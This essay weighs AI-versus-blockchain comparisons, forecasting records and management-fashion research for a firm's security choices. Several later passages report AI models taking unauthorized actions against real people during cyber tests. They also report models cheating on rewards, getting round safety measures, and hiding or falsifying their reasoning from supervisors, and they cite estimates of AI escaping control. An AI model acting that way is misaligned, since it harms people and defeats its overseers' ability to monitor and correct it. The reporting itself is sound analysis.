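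The most detailed exchange has been with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the essay in which AI soon surpasses people. Scott Alexander, one of its contributors, considers the main point of dispute to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds something better still. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie mostly outside the software, in things like regulation and the need for real-world experience. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

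The two sides later listed what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides regard AI as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys it within a decade. They doubt that a laboratory could build it simply by making models larger, while their three co-authors gave median dates for its arrival of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

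The two camps' agreement is more useful than their dispute to an organization choosing controls today. All five authors say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems by itself. They also thought that an AI might still fail in 2029 at a task as simple as booking a flight. Both camps would advise the broker to restrict its agents' access and assume that the agents will sometimes fail badly.

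Some of their shared forecasts quickly came into doubt, however. They said that AI would be unable to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, and that it would not independently discover new science by early 2029. By May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Mathematics needs no laboratory, so a stricter reader might say that the forecast about science still stands. The forecast about long periods of work is harder to defend, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves soon had evidence against it.

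### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said in 2026

In April 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with 15 colleagues, reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had begun to reach the top of most major benchmarks. They had asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which involves forms, a privacy policy and a review. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where its login details were stored, which a person had to fix, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app took only $25. The researchers warned Apple to expect automated spam.

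A month later Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with almost no help.

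They still think that reliability lags behind accuracy. They and their coauthors want developers to measure the two separately, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard University. The paper on the app cites their own finding that agents' average accuracy has improved drastically but reliability much more slowly. A firm can plan around an agent that fails on the same hard cases every time, but not one that fails unpredictably, even if both average 95 percent accuracy.

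They have kept their overall position despite these gains, but they now state one condition more prominently. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. In September 2025, the two had made the same concession only in a footnote and had written that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improvement. In October 2026, Narayanan was still defending the comparison with past technologies on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast.

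The condition has become harder to set aside. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes coding agents that now write and edit entire files of the company's software, and warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Speeding up research that people still direct falls short of AI building its own successors, but anyone who relies on the framework should check the condition regularly.

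### Attackers, competitors and suppliers

Slow diffusion gives a company the most reassurance about its competitors. A stockbroker's rivals have to rebuild their own procedures before AI gives them much of an advantage, so the firm's directors have less reason to rush to buy tools for every department. Slow diffusion offers less reassurance about suppliers, because a software company can switch on an AI feature for all its customers overnight. The stockbroker is exposed from that day, even if its staff take years to learn to use the feature well.

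Slow adoption by organizations offers no protection from attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their account of AI's economic effects but was much more worried about its risks. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop abilities that even its developers didn't foresee.

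Kapoor and Narayanan base their answer on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find its flaws. For years, fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They have mainly strengthened defence, because software makers can test their own code more thoroughly than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, that teenagers once brought down leading websites, and that AI might upset the balance again. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

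The broker has more in common with the hospitals than with the software makers. It buys most of its software, so it can't search the code for flaws and must wait for the supplier's patch, then test and install it. That work moves at the pace of organizational change, which the essay describes as slow. Attackers may not have to wait long for better tools, since Kapoor and Narayanan say freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Faster progress in AI labs could therefore improve attacks on the broker long before it improved the broker's productivity. A director could fully accept the comparison with electricity and still have good reason to approve the head of technology's request for stronger defences.

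## The view that the comparison leaves organizations unprepared

Some people who follow AI closely think the comparison with blockchain is harmful because a board that expects AI to disappoint will delay defences it soon needs. They argue that people group AI with hyped technologies because doing so supports a conclusion they already favour. They add that forecasters who expected slow progress have mostly been wrong, and that AI, unlike blockchain, can take actions nobody asked for. Most of them write about forecasting or AI laboratories and seldom discuss the boards of ordinary companies, so whether fast progress leaves firms unprepared needs separate testing.

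### Choosing a class to fit the conclusion

The dispute about classes long predates ChatGPT. In October 2005, members of the extropy-chat mailing list argued about whether anyone could forecast when AI would arrive. The economist Robin Hanson thought that comparisons with other cases would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, disagreed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). He thought that no past situation was similar enough, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the result ought to be.

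Hanson suggested that even for something completely new, a forecaster could use as a reference class all the occasions when someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened, then count how many of those events came about and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who proposes this class already has a good idea of what it will contain. He asked why the forecaster shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of the cases, so the forecaster would also have to decide which ones belonged, and would more easily remember those that suited the argument.

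Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for Kahneman's textbook because other teams writing school curricula were the obvious comparison and Fox already knew how they had fared. Yudkowsky thought that a forecaster who doesn't know how a dozen or so nearly identical attempts turned out has only analogies.

The same objection applies to the broker's directors if they compare AI with blockchain, the metaverse and quantum computing, a list drawn from memory that contains only disappointments. A list of every technology vendors had pitched to the board since 2010 might also include cloud computing and mobile trading apps, which the broker now relies on. The directors could avoid this by first agreeing on a rule for inclusion, then asking someone else to find the cases that fit it. The objection is weaker against base rates taken from Gartner's old charts, because the analysts chose those technologies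 years before the current wave of AI.

Yudkowsky later named the practice "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours the opposite conclusion, and neither has to examine the thing they are arguing about. In one online discussion, both sides used examples whose outcomes they already knew. An opponent pointed to repeated warnings that coal or food was about to run out and end economic growth. The details often looked convincing, but anyone who had relied on the record of earlier decades would have correctly predicted that growth would continue. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which people could have dismissed because nothing like them had happened before.

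Yudkowsky trusts the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, when a forecaster has a dozen cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other, such as when predicting how long Christmas shopping will take. For a question about the world in 20 years, he thinks that choosing one of a hundred possible reference classes amounts to assuming the answer. He would instead study the causes at work and accept a wide range of possible outcomes.

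Defenders of the outside view reply that people reason badly from the details of a case, as Kahneman's team did, so even a poor reference class may beat the best inside view they are likely to manage. They also point to the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A contestant estimating the chance of a coup in Venezuela could start from the coup rate among Latin American countries, oil exporters or governments with collapsing currencies. The contestant has to choose among these by judgement, yet Tetlock's work suggests that forecasters do worse when they ignore such classes. Defenders argue that if the freedom to choose a class made the method useless, it should have failed in the tournaments too.

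Forecasting is easier in the tournaments, though, because contestants can draw on many past coups and elections and can find out whether they were right. A board estimating the chance of an AI-assisted break-in has only a few years of patchy cases to draw on, and may never learn whether its estimate was good.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" had become misleading. People used it for counting similar cases (a reference class), but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, or doubting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the other uses seemed credible because counting cases had done well in forecasting research.

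A director who says AI will disappoint "on the outside view" may have counted past cases, or may only feel that the presentation sounds familiar. Kokotajlo asks people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name their method instead. He uses "analogy" for comparisons with fewer cases and looser similarities than a reference class requires. By that standard, a comparison with blockchain alone is an analogy, and directors should give it less weight than a base rate.

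Kokotajlo's readers disagreed about the remedy. One reviewer noted that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes giving up those words, and suggested asking speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his original proposal. Another reader kept using "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from how a thing works. A chairperson could follow any of them by asking which cases the director has in mind.

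This argument weakens a reason for expecting AI to be harmless without giving a reason to think it is dangerous. Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons has also picked a reference class and has to defend that choice. Participants in the tennis dispute wanted a dated record of each method's forecasts to see which did better. Nobody has compiled exactly that for AI, but several people have now checked recent forecasts against events.

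### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. He had been accused of falling for hype after arguing in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*).

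| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
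| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. A director would often have been about right to cut such promises by half, but badly wrong to ignore them.

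Two of the worst misses in the table are Todd's own, though on both tests he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

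Other checks give a less one-sided result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey was close on most tests. Respondents expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 40.7 percent. They probably followed AI more closely than Todd's superforecasters did. If so, underestimation depends a good deal on who is asked. Their one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Hacking skill is the ability that matters most to the broker's request for better defences, but a single test is weak evidence that people underestimate it in general.

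Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, however. According to Todd, it gave the largest AI company $38 billion in yearly revenue by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

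### Forecasts for the next few years

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of reaching the first milestone by the end of 2028.

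Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They calculated that AI's contribution to research had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. METR's estimate is also rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

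Forecasts based on the details of AI research can change a lot in a short time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. That milestone is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The group says it revises in both directions, and these changes followed real evidence. Even so, a board that tied its budget to such a forecast would have to revise the budget every quarter.

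Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of the same evidence but expects a longer wait. He and Kokotajlo debated with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagree about whether AI systems can keep improving themselves with a fixed supply of computing power. If each generation of AI used the same chips much more efficiently to design the next, several years of progress might fit into months. Erdil sees too little evidence for that and puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

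Erdil, however, does not dismiss AI as another blockchain. By the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan whichever of their probabilities is right. Erdil sees up to a one in five chance of an upheaval within three years, so his view would give a director little justification for ignoring AI.

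### A product that can act

Some people reject the comparison with earlier bubbles on commercial grounds. In *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, concedes that some AI companies look overvalued and that others use the label with little connection to the technology. But it argues that the leading companies earn real money and that prices have collapsed. According to an OpenAI figure it cites, using a model became 99 percent cheaper in 18 months. Solar power took almost 40 years to fall in price by as much. The price drop is a reason to expect AI to last, but it also lowers costs for attackers.

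To the worried group, the more basic difference is that an AI agent chooses its own steps towards its goal and may take some its owner would forbid. The broker's blockchain pilot could have wasted money, and a thief could have stolen whatever it stored, but the software never pursued a goal. Ordinary trading programs have also lost money while running unattended, but a programmer can usually trace the loss to a written rule. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models took unauthorized actions against real people outside the tests, although no real-world harm followed.

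People inside the AI companies have similar fears about stronger systems. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both have models far more powerful than those on sale, and that these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

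Mills describes two causes. The first is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include getting round safety measures. The second is that supervisors have relied on reading a model's written reasoning before it acts, but according to the people Mills spoke to, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

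The employees disagree about how to respond. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use, and several said they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

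The sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot inspect the tests, and two dozen people may not represent companies with thousands of staff. A wish for publicity is a weak explanation for the rumours of a product too powerful to sell, because the employees were accusing their own executives and delays cost both companies money. The report is better evidence about the companies' unreleased models than about the agents that the broker's staff use, which run on weaker systems.

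The broker could still be harmed by a model that it never bought and that nobody has released. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Experience with blockchain does not prepare organizations for this form of risk from others' use, in which the "other" may be a system that its owner no longer controls.

The most alarming estimates concern much more capable versions of such systems. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (2026), another of Patel's interviews. He gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

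### From fast progress to poor preparation

A stockbroker can do almost nothing about the outcome Christiano fears, so a broker who spends nothing on it isn't underprepared, however large the loss. The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil should therefore affect governments and AI laboratories far more than the broker's budget. The broker can prepare for the next year or two of better attack tools and more independent agents, about which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less.

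For those nearer risks, underestimating AI leaves an organization underprepared only when the error changes which measures it buys. The broker's package of faster patching and better monitoring pays for itself if the yearly chance of a A$10 million intrusion exceeds about 3.3 percent. Suppose the directors put the chance at 2 percent, but better AI has raised it to 4. They would be wrong to refuse the package, which would remove A$240,000 of expected loss for A$200,000. If they had estimated 5 percent when the true chance was 10, they would have bought it anyway. However, boards choose among many measures with different break-even points, so a larger underestimate will lead them to turn down more measures that are worth buying.

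Timing can matter more than the percentage. Suppose the broker needs 18 months to replace an old client system and wants to finish before AI agents can work reliably on three-hour tasks. A board that shared the usual forecast of December 2026 would have started in June 2025. Models reached that level in April 2026, so the old system would have stayed in use for eight months longer than the board thought safe. The example is useful only to the extent that performance on three-hour tests predicts the ability to carry out a break-in.

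That link is weaker than the forecasting record makes it look. Most of the tests that Todd scored measure mathematics and programming, and mathematical proofs don't help attackers. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what models could do, but they correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Attackers can move faster than the economy, but showing that they have done so requires records of break-ins and losses.

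Todd's scores do not include managers as a separate group. If managers think like the general public, they have probably underestimated AI, but comparing it with blockchain may have had nothing to do with their mistake. Todd's own errors came from misreading trends, not from comparing AI with an earlier fad. To blame the comparison, one would need to show that managers who make it spend less on defence than similar managers who don't.

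Even a board that badly underestimates AI may spend enough on security. Patching software promptly and restricting access also protect a firm against ordinary criminals, and directors who still think AI is overrated may approve the money after a regulator's letter or a break-in at a rival.

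## The view that organizations follow fashion instead of assessing risk

Researchers who study management fashion think that organizations often adopt a technique or technology because respected firms have it, and because investors, journalists and staff expect a well-run company to have it too. A board might therefore approve better defences after a regulator's letter or a break-in at a rival without ever estimating the risk itself. If firms also make decisions about AI this way, a director's memory of blockchain may have little effect on what the firm does, because the firm will copy its peers anyway.

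### How a management fashion spreads

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) set out the main theory. A management fashion is a passing shared belief that a technique or technology is at the forefront of good management. Shareholders, employees and others whose support a company needs expect its managers to be rational, which means pursuing important goals by efficient means. Often nobody can tell which means are efficient, so managers show that they are rational by using techniques that these people already believe in. The same people also expect managers to keep improving, and a company managed the same way for decades would not seem to be making progress, so belief in any one technique can't last long.

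Consulting firms, management gurus, business magazines and business schools supply the new techniques. Abrahamson calls them fashion setters. They compete to be first to sense what managers are beginning to want, find a technique that fits, and make a persuasive case for it, so he does not think they simply push fads onto gullible managers. They usually describe a gap between how companies perform and how they should, and present the technique as the best way to close it. Some writers dramatize the gap by frightening managers with ruin and tempting them with stardom. The evidence for a technique may be careful research or just a success story. In the 1980s, for example, some argued that American companies should use quality circles because thriving Japanese companies did.

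Abrahamson's main example of the bell-shaped curve that fashions tend to follow is quality circles, groups of workers who met to discuss how to make better products. The number of articles about them rose quickly in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983 and was back where it started by 1986. By one estimate, 90 percent of the Fortune 500 adopted quality circles in the early 1980s, but a later survey found that more than 80 percent of the Fortune 500 adopters had dropped them by 1987.

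A technique can become popular and then fade for reasons other than fashion. Abrahamson points out that a regulator might require it and later drop the requirement, or the problem it solved might go away. If many Australian brokers published AI policies in the months after ASIC's letter, they might be responding to ASIC rather than copying one another.

Managers have mixed reasons for following a fashion. Some want to look original without looking odd, and they can do so by adopting a technique that only leading firms use. Less admired firms copy more admired ones, which then move on to something new to set themselves apart again. But managers also have real problems, such as a foreign competitor with better products, and hope that the new technique will help. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, complained that both critics and admirers of the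 theory of management fashion had overlooked this practical motive and treated the theory as an account of managers' psychological weaknesses.

One of Abrahamson's propositions contradicts the idea that blockchain made managers wary. Abrahamson expects more fashions when managers are disappointed, because frustrated people are readier to believe in a new remedy, and when it fails they are ready for the next one. A company that lost money on blockchain might therefore be more eager for AI than one that never tried blockchain. Abrahamson offered this as a hypothesis to test, and the example was American managers who were losing ground to Japanese companies and were disappointed with their results in general, not with a particular purchase.

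In a later article also titled *Management Fashion* (1999), Abrahamson and Fairchild found that writing about a fashion was enthusiastic, emotional and poorly reasoned as the fashion rose, then calmer and more qualified as it fell. They regard this as superstitious learning, in which people feel they are learning but misread the connection between what they did and what happened next. The most careful writing about a technique therefore tends to appear after many companies have decided whether to use it.

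### Shared visions of a technology

Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller developed a related theory for information technology in *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (1997). An organizing vision is an idea shared by many organizations about what a new technology is for and how companies should use it. It helps people make sense of the technology, makes buying it seem legitimate, and brings together those who will sell, install and run it. Swanson and Ramiller think this shared vision matters from the start, whereas earlier researchers had thought that the first adopters judged a technology on its merits and only later ones followed the crowd.

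The broker's staff have begun using AI agents, which vendors often present as digital workers who never tire. A director who accepts that picture will naturally ask how many hours the agents save, but may not ask how many client accounts a faulty one could close before anyone noticed. The vision can therefore affect which risks a board considers, even if nobody has said anything false.

Swanson, Ramiller and Wang (2025), in *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world*, reviewed more than 150 publications that cited the theory, covering about 46 technologies. They group this work by how people promote a vision, how others receive it, and how organizations put it into practice (enactment). If a vendor promoted agents to the broker and the board welcomed the idea, but staff carried on as before, that would be symbolic adoption, meaning adoption in name only. The review shows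 that many researchers find the theory useful, which is weaker support than successful predictions would be. Swanson and colleagues concede that its influence has mostly stayed within their own field, and they ask whether newer technologies create problems for it.

Swanson and Ramiller also distinguish mindful from mindless innovation. A mindful firm reasons about a new technology from its own circumstances, while a mindless one acts without that reasoning, often because others are acting. The broker's board would be mindful if it asked which client records an agent can reach, who would notice a mistake, and how quickly the firm could reverse it. It could then sensibly buy the agents or turn them down.

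Refusing a technology can be as mindless as buying it. A director who votes against controls on agents because "we heard all this about blockchain" is relying on a fact about the technology market, not about the broker. The argument would be mindful if it rested on something in the broker's own blockchain pilot that is likely to recur, such as a supplier that never delivered or staff who had no use for the system.

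### What companies gained by following

Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, tested whether following technology fashions pays. Wang studied 109 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1994 and 2003. All of them were on Fortune magazine's list of most admired companies and had answered an annual survey about their technology budgets. The survey covered eight technologies, or practices that depended on technology, that had each been in fashion:

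- application service providers, which rent out software over a network
- business process reengineering, the redesign of a company's work from scratch
- customer relationship management
- data warehouses, which pool a company's records for analysis
- e-commerce
- enterprise resource planning, which runs functions such as accounts and stock on one system
- groupware, which helps teams work together
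- knowledge management

Wang counted how often each company's name appeared in articles that also mentioned one of these technologies while the technology was growing in popularity. When such mentions rose by 1 percent, the company's reputation score was 0.52 percent higher the following year, even if the company had not invested in the technology. Companies that did invest also gained 0.66 points, on a scale from 1 to 10, for every $1 million they spent. That rate can't apply to large budgets, because about $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

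Chief executives gained as well. A 1 percent rise in mentions was associated with about 0.27 percent more salary and bonus the next year. Each $1 million a company invested in fashionable technology was associated with about $45,000 more pay for its chief executive, regardless of the company's performance. Companies gained reputation from a technology only if they adopted it before press coverage peaked.

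Wang found a different pattern in financial performance, measured as the sum of each company's returns on assets, equity and sales. Companies that had merely appeared in the press alongside a fashionable technology did no better or worse afterwards. Those that had invested more in one than their peers did worse the next year, but better by the third. A chief executive who approved such an investment could therefore receive a raise while the disruption was still reducing the company's returns.

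These are correlations and may have other explanations. Journalists may write more about companies that people already admire, and a confident chief executive may be good at securing both a large budget and a large bonus. Staw and Epstein dealt with part of this problem in an earlier study of management techniques.

In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They counted articles linking each company with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment. They also used data from Easton and Jarrell's interviews with managers to identify which companies had really adopted total quality management, a company-wide system for improving quality. Over three to five years, neither the publicity nor the practice had a significant effect on financial performance. Yet executives and financial analysts admired the companies linked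 with these techniques more, and thought them more innovative and better managed. Staw and Epstein allowed for each company's size, financial results and earlier reputation, so existing fame is a less likely explanation.

Publicity about total quality management (TQM) and actual adoption of it each improved a company's reputation, after controlling for the other. Techniques like TQM raised ratings of innovation and management quality, but had no significant effect on ratings of financial soundness, which an analyst can check against the accounts. Like innovation and management quality, safe use of AI is hard for outsiders to check, so publicity might influence their opinion of it too.

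Chief executives of companies linked with the techniques received higher salaries and bonuses. Their long-term pay, which usually depends on meeting performance goals, did not change. The broker could therefore tie part of its executives' pay to measured results, such as how quickly staff install urgent patches.

Easton and Jarrell's interviews also give a rough measure of symbolic adoption. They approached 207 companies that seemed to have TQM, based on sources such as annual reports, job titles and press releases. Fourteen declined, and 17 had no TQM system. The researchers interviewed managers at the other 176 and judged that 53 had not made an adequate effort. So 70 of the 193 companies they could classify, or 36 percent, seemed to have TQM but had little or none. Some of the 70 may never have claimed to have a full system, since a single mention of a quality method in an annual report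 could put a company on the list. But the interviewees were mostly the managers in charge of quality, who had reason to describe their programmes generously.

### Fashions that did not pass

Wang also found that most of the eight technologies stayed in use after the excitement died down. They became part of companies' ordinary systems, usually after a year or two of disruption. By contrast, many companies abandoned quality circles and TQM once they went out of fashion. Even if a director is right that AI is a fashion, the technology may stay in use after the fashion passes. The broker probably takes orders through e-commerce and keeps its client records in a customer relationship management database, and both technologies were once fashionable.

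This seems to conflict with The Economist's estimate that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment never come back. But Wang's list contained only technologies that had attracted enough corporate spending for a survey to ask about them, and many hyped technologies probably never do. Blockchain, which 1 percent of CIOs had adopted in 2018, might not have made such a list, while AI, which a quarter of American businesses use, almost certainly would. For a board deciding whether AI will last, fashionable technologies that large companies had already paid for are a closer comparison than everything vendors have hyped. Eight cases from the 1990s and early 2000s are too few for a precise base rate, though.

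*Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) describes two opposing forces that decide whether a technique lasts. Consultants and publishers earn more from new ideas than old ones, so as a technique ages they have more reason to discredit it. But the longer people use a technique, the more they take it for granted. Around 1900, American employers experimented with company churches, company towns and paid holidays, and only the holidays became normal. A technique like a quality circle ends when its members stop meeting, but a technology may be more likely to last because a company stores its records in it and trains people to use it, which makes it expensive to remove.

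Falling press coverage is therefore weak evidence that companies are giving something up. Aksom argues that journalists often turn to the next fashion just as the previous one is becoming routine. Even if articles about AI agents become rarer in 2028, the broker's agents may still be handling client paperwork.

### AI hype inside organizations

Research on how companies deal with AI hype is recent and small-scale. *AI in Action* reports seven case studies of organizations trying to use AI. The paper uses the term "hype translation" for the process in which people inside an organization interpret the expectations surrounding AI, negotiate over them and turn them into work. Leaders and staff first have to agree on what AI means for them. Departments then coordinate, people adjust their ideas about their jobs, and managers keep signalling that the project matters. Depending on how these activities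 combine, the outcome may be transformative, operational or illusionary.

At the broker, an illusionary outcome might be a well-publicized AI programme that hardly anyone uses, an operational one might be agents that fill in forms faster, and a transformative one might be a redesigned process for taking on new clients. Symbolic adoption can therefore be a stage that some organizations get past. Seven cases can show how this happens, but they can't establish how common it is.

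Abrahamson and Piazza (2020) point out in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* that social media has also changed how managers hear about new practices and how those practices spread. According to the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026), Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi studied one such case by analysing 200,000 posts on X from the five months after ChatGPT's launch. Users called ChatGPT everything from nonsense to revolutionary. In most hype, a company presents a grand vision and the public absorbs it. ChatGPT was different because anyone could try it immediately, and people used the discussion to teach one another what it could and couldn't do. As they learned more, the wildest predictions disappeared from the discussion, but interest remained.

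Abrahamson and Fairchild found that careful reasoning about a fashion came only as interest declined, but with ChatGPT it came while interest was still high. Brattström and Hamadi advise managers to follow what the public is discovering as well as what experts say, to avoid judging a technology's value early, and to let employees try new tools safely. A manager who dismissed all the talk about ChatGPT would have missed useful information.

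This kind of learning probably works less well for the risks that matter most to the broker. Anyone could check within minutes whether ChatGPT wrote a good letter, but an ordinary user cannot test whether an agent is safe with thousands of client accounts. Attackers seldom reveal which methods worked, and their victims often keep quiet. The posts were also written before most people had used an agent, and not necessarily by managers.

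### What the theory implies about risk

Fashion researchers mostly studied why organizations adopt things, not how they handle danger. The predictions below are therefore inferences from their work and can be tested against surveys of what companies have done about AI risk.

If this view is right, companies will probably adopt AI in name quickly. A public announcement costs little, and Wang's companies gained reputation without investing, but only while coverage was rising. The soft drinks company that renamed itself Long Blockchain sought a similar reward from investors. Some companies that announce an AI strategy will use little AI, so their own use will carry less risk than their announcements suggest.

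AI governance should spread in name just as quickly, because it can also become a fashion. Consultants can sell frameworks for it, magazines can praise companies that lead in it, and a firm without an AI policy can come to look badly run. Outsiders can see when a company publishes a set of principles or appoints a committee. The principles may have substance, and writing them may be a sensible first step, but this view predicts that many companies will stop there.

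Working controls should arrive more slowly. If the broker limits each agent to the accounts it is working on, investors and journalists probably won't notice. The cost and inconvenience are immediate, while the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. The firm's chief executive might earn praise for an AI policy that cost A$30,000 to write, but none for the A$200,000 package of faster patching and better monitoring. A board that follows fashion never weighs the package's cost against the expected loss it removes, so it could reject the package without underestimating the risk.

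Regulation may weaken this effect, because supervisors can look inside a company in a way journalists can't. But inspectors can reward conformity too. Staw and Epstein cite a study of American hospitals in which a national accreditation body gave better ratings to hospitals that used TQM the way other hospitals did. The broker would have a reason to copy the standard wording if ASIC's staff compared its policy with those of its rivals, and a reason to limit its agents' access if the staff asked for a list of everything each agent can reach.

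Wang's findings on timing also suggest that companies will gain less reputation from attending to AI governance once coverage of it passes its peak. They will probably keep using the agents, though, and the risk from their own use of AI could then grow while their boards' attention moves elsewhere.

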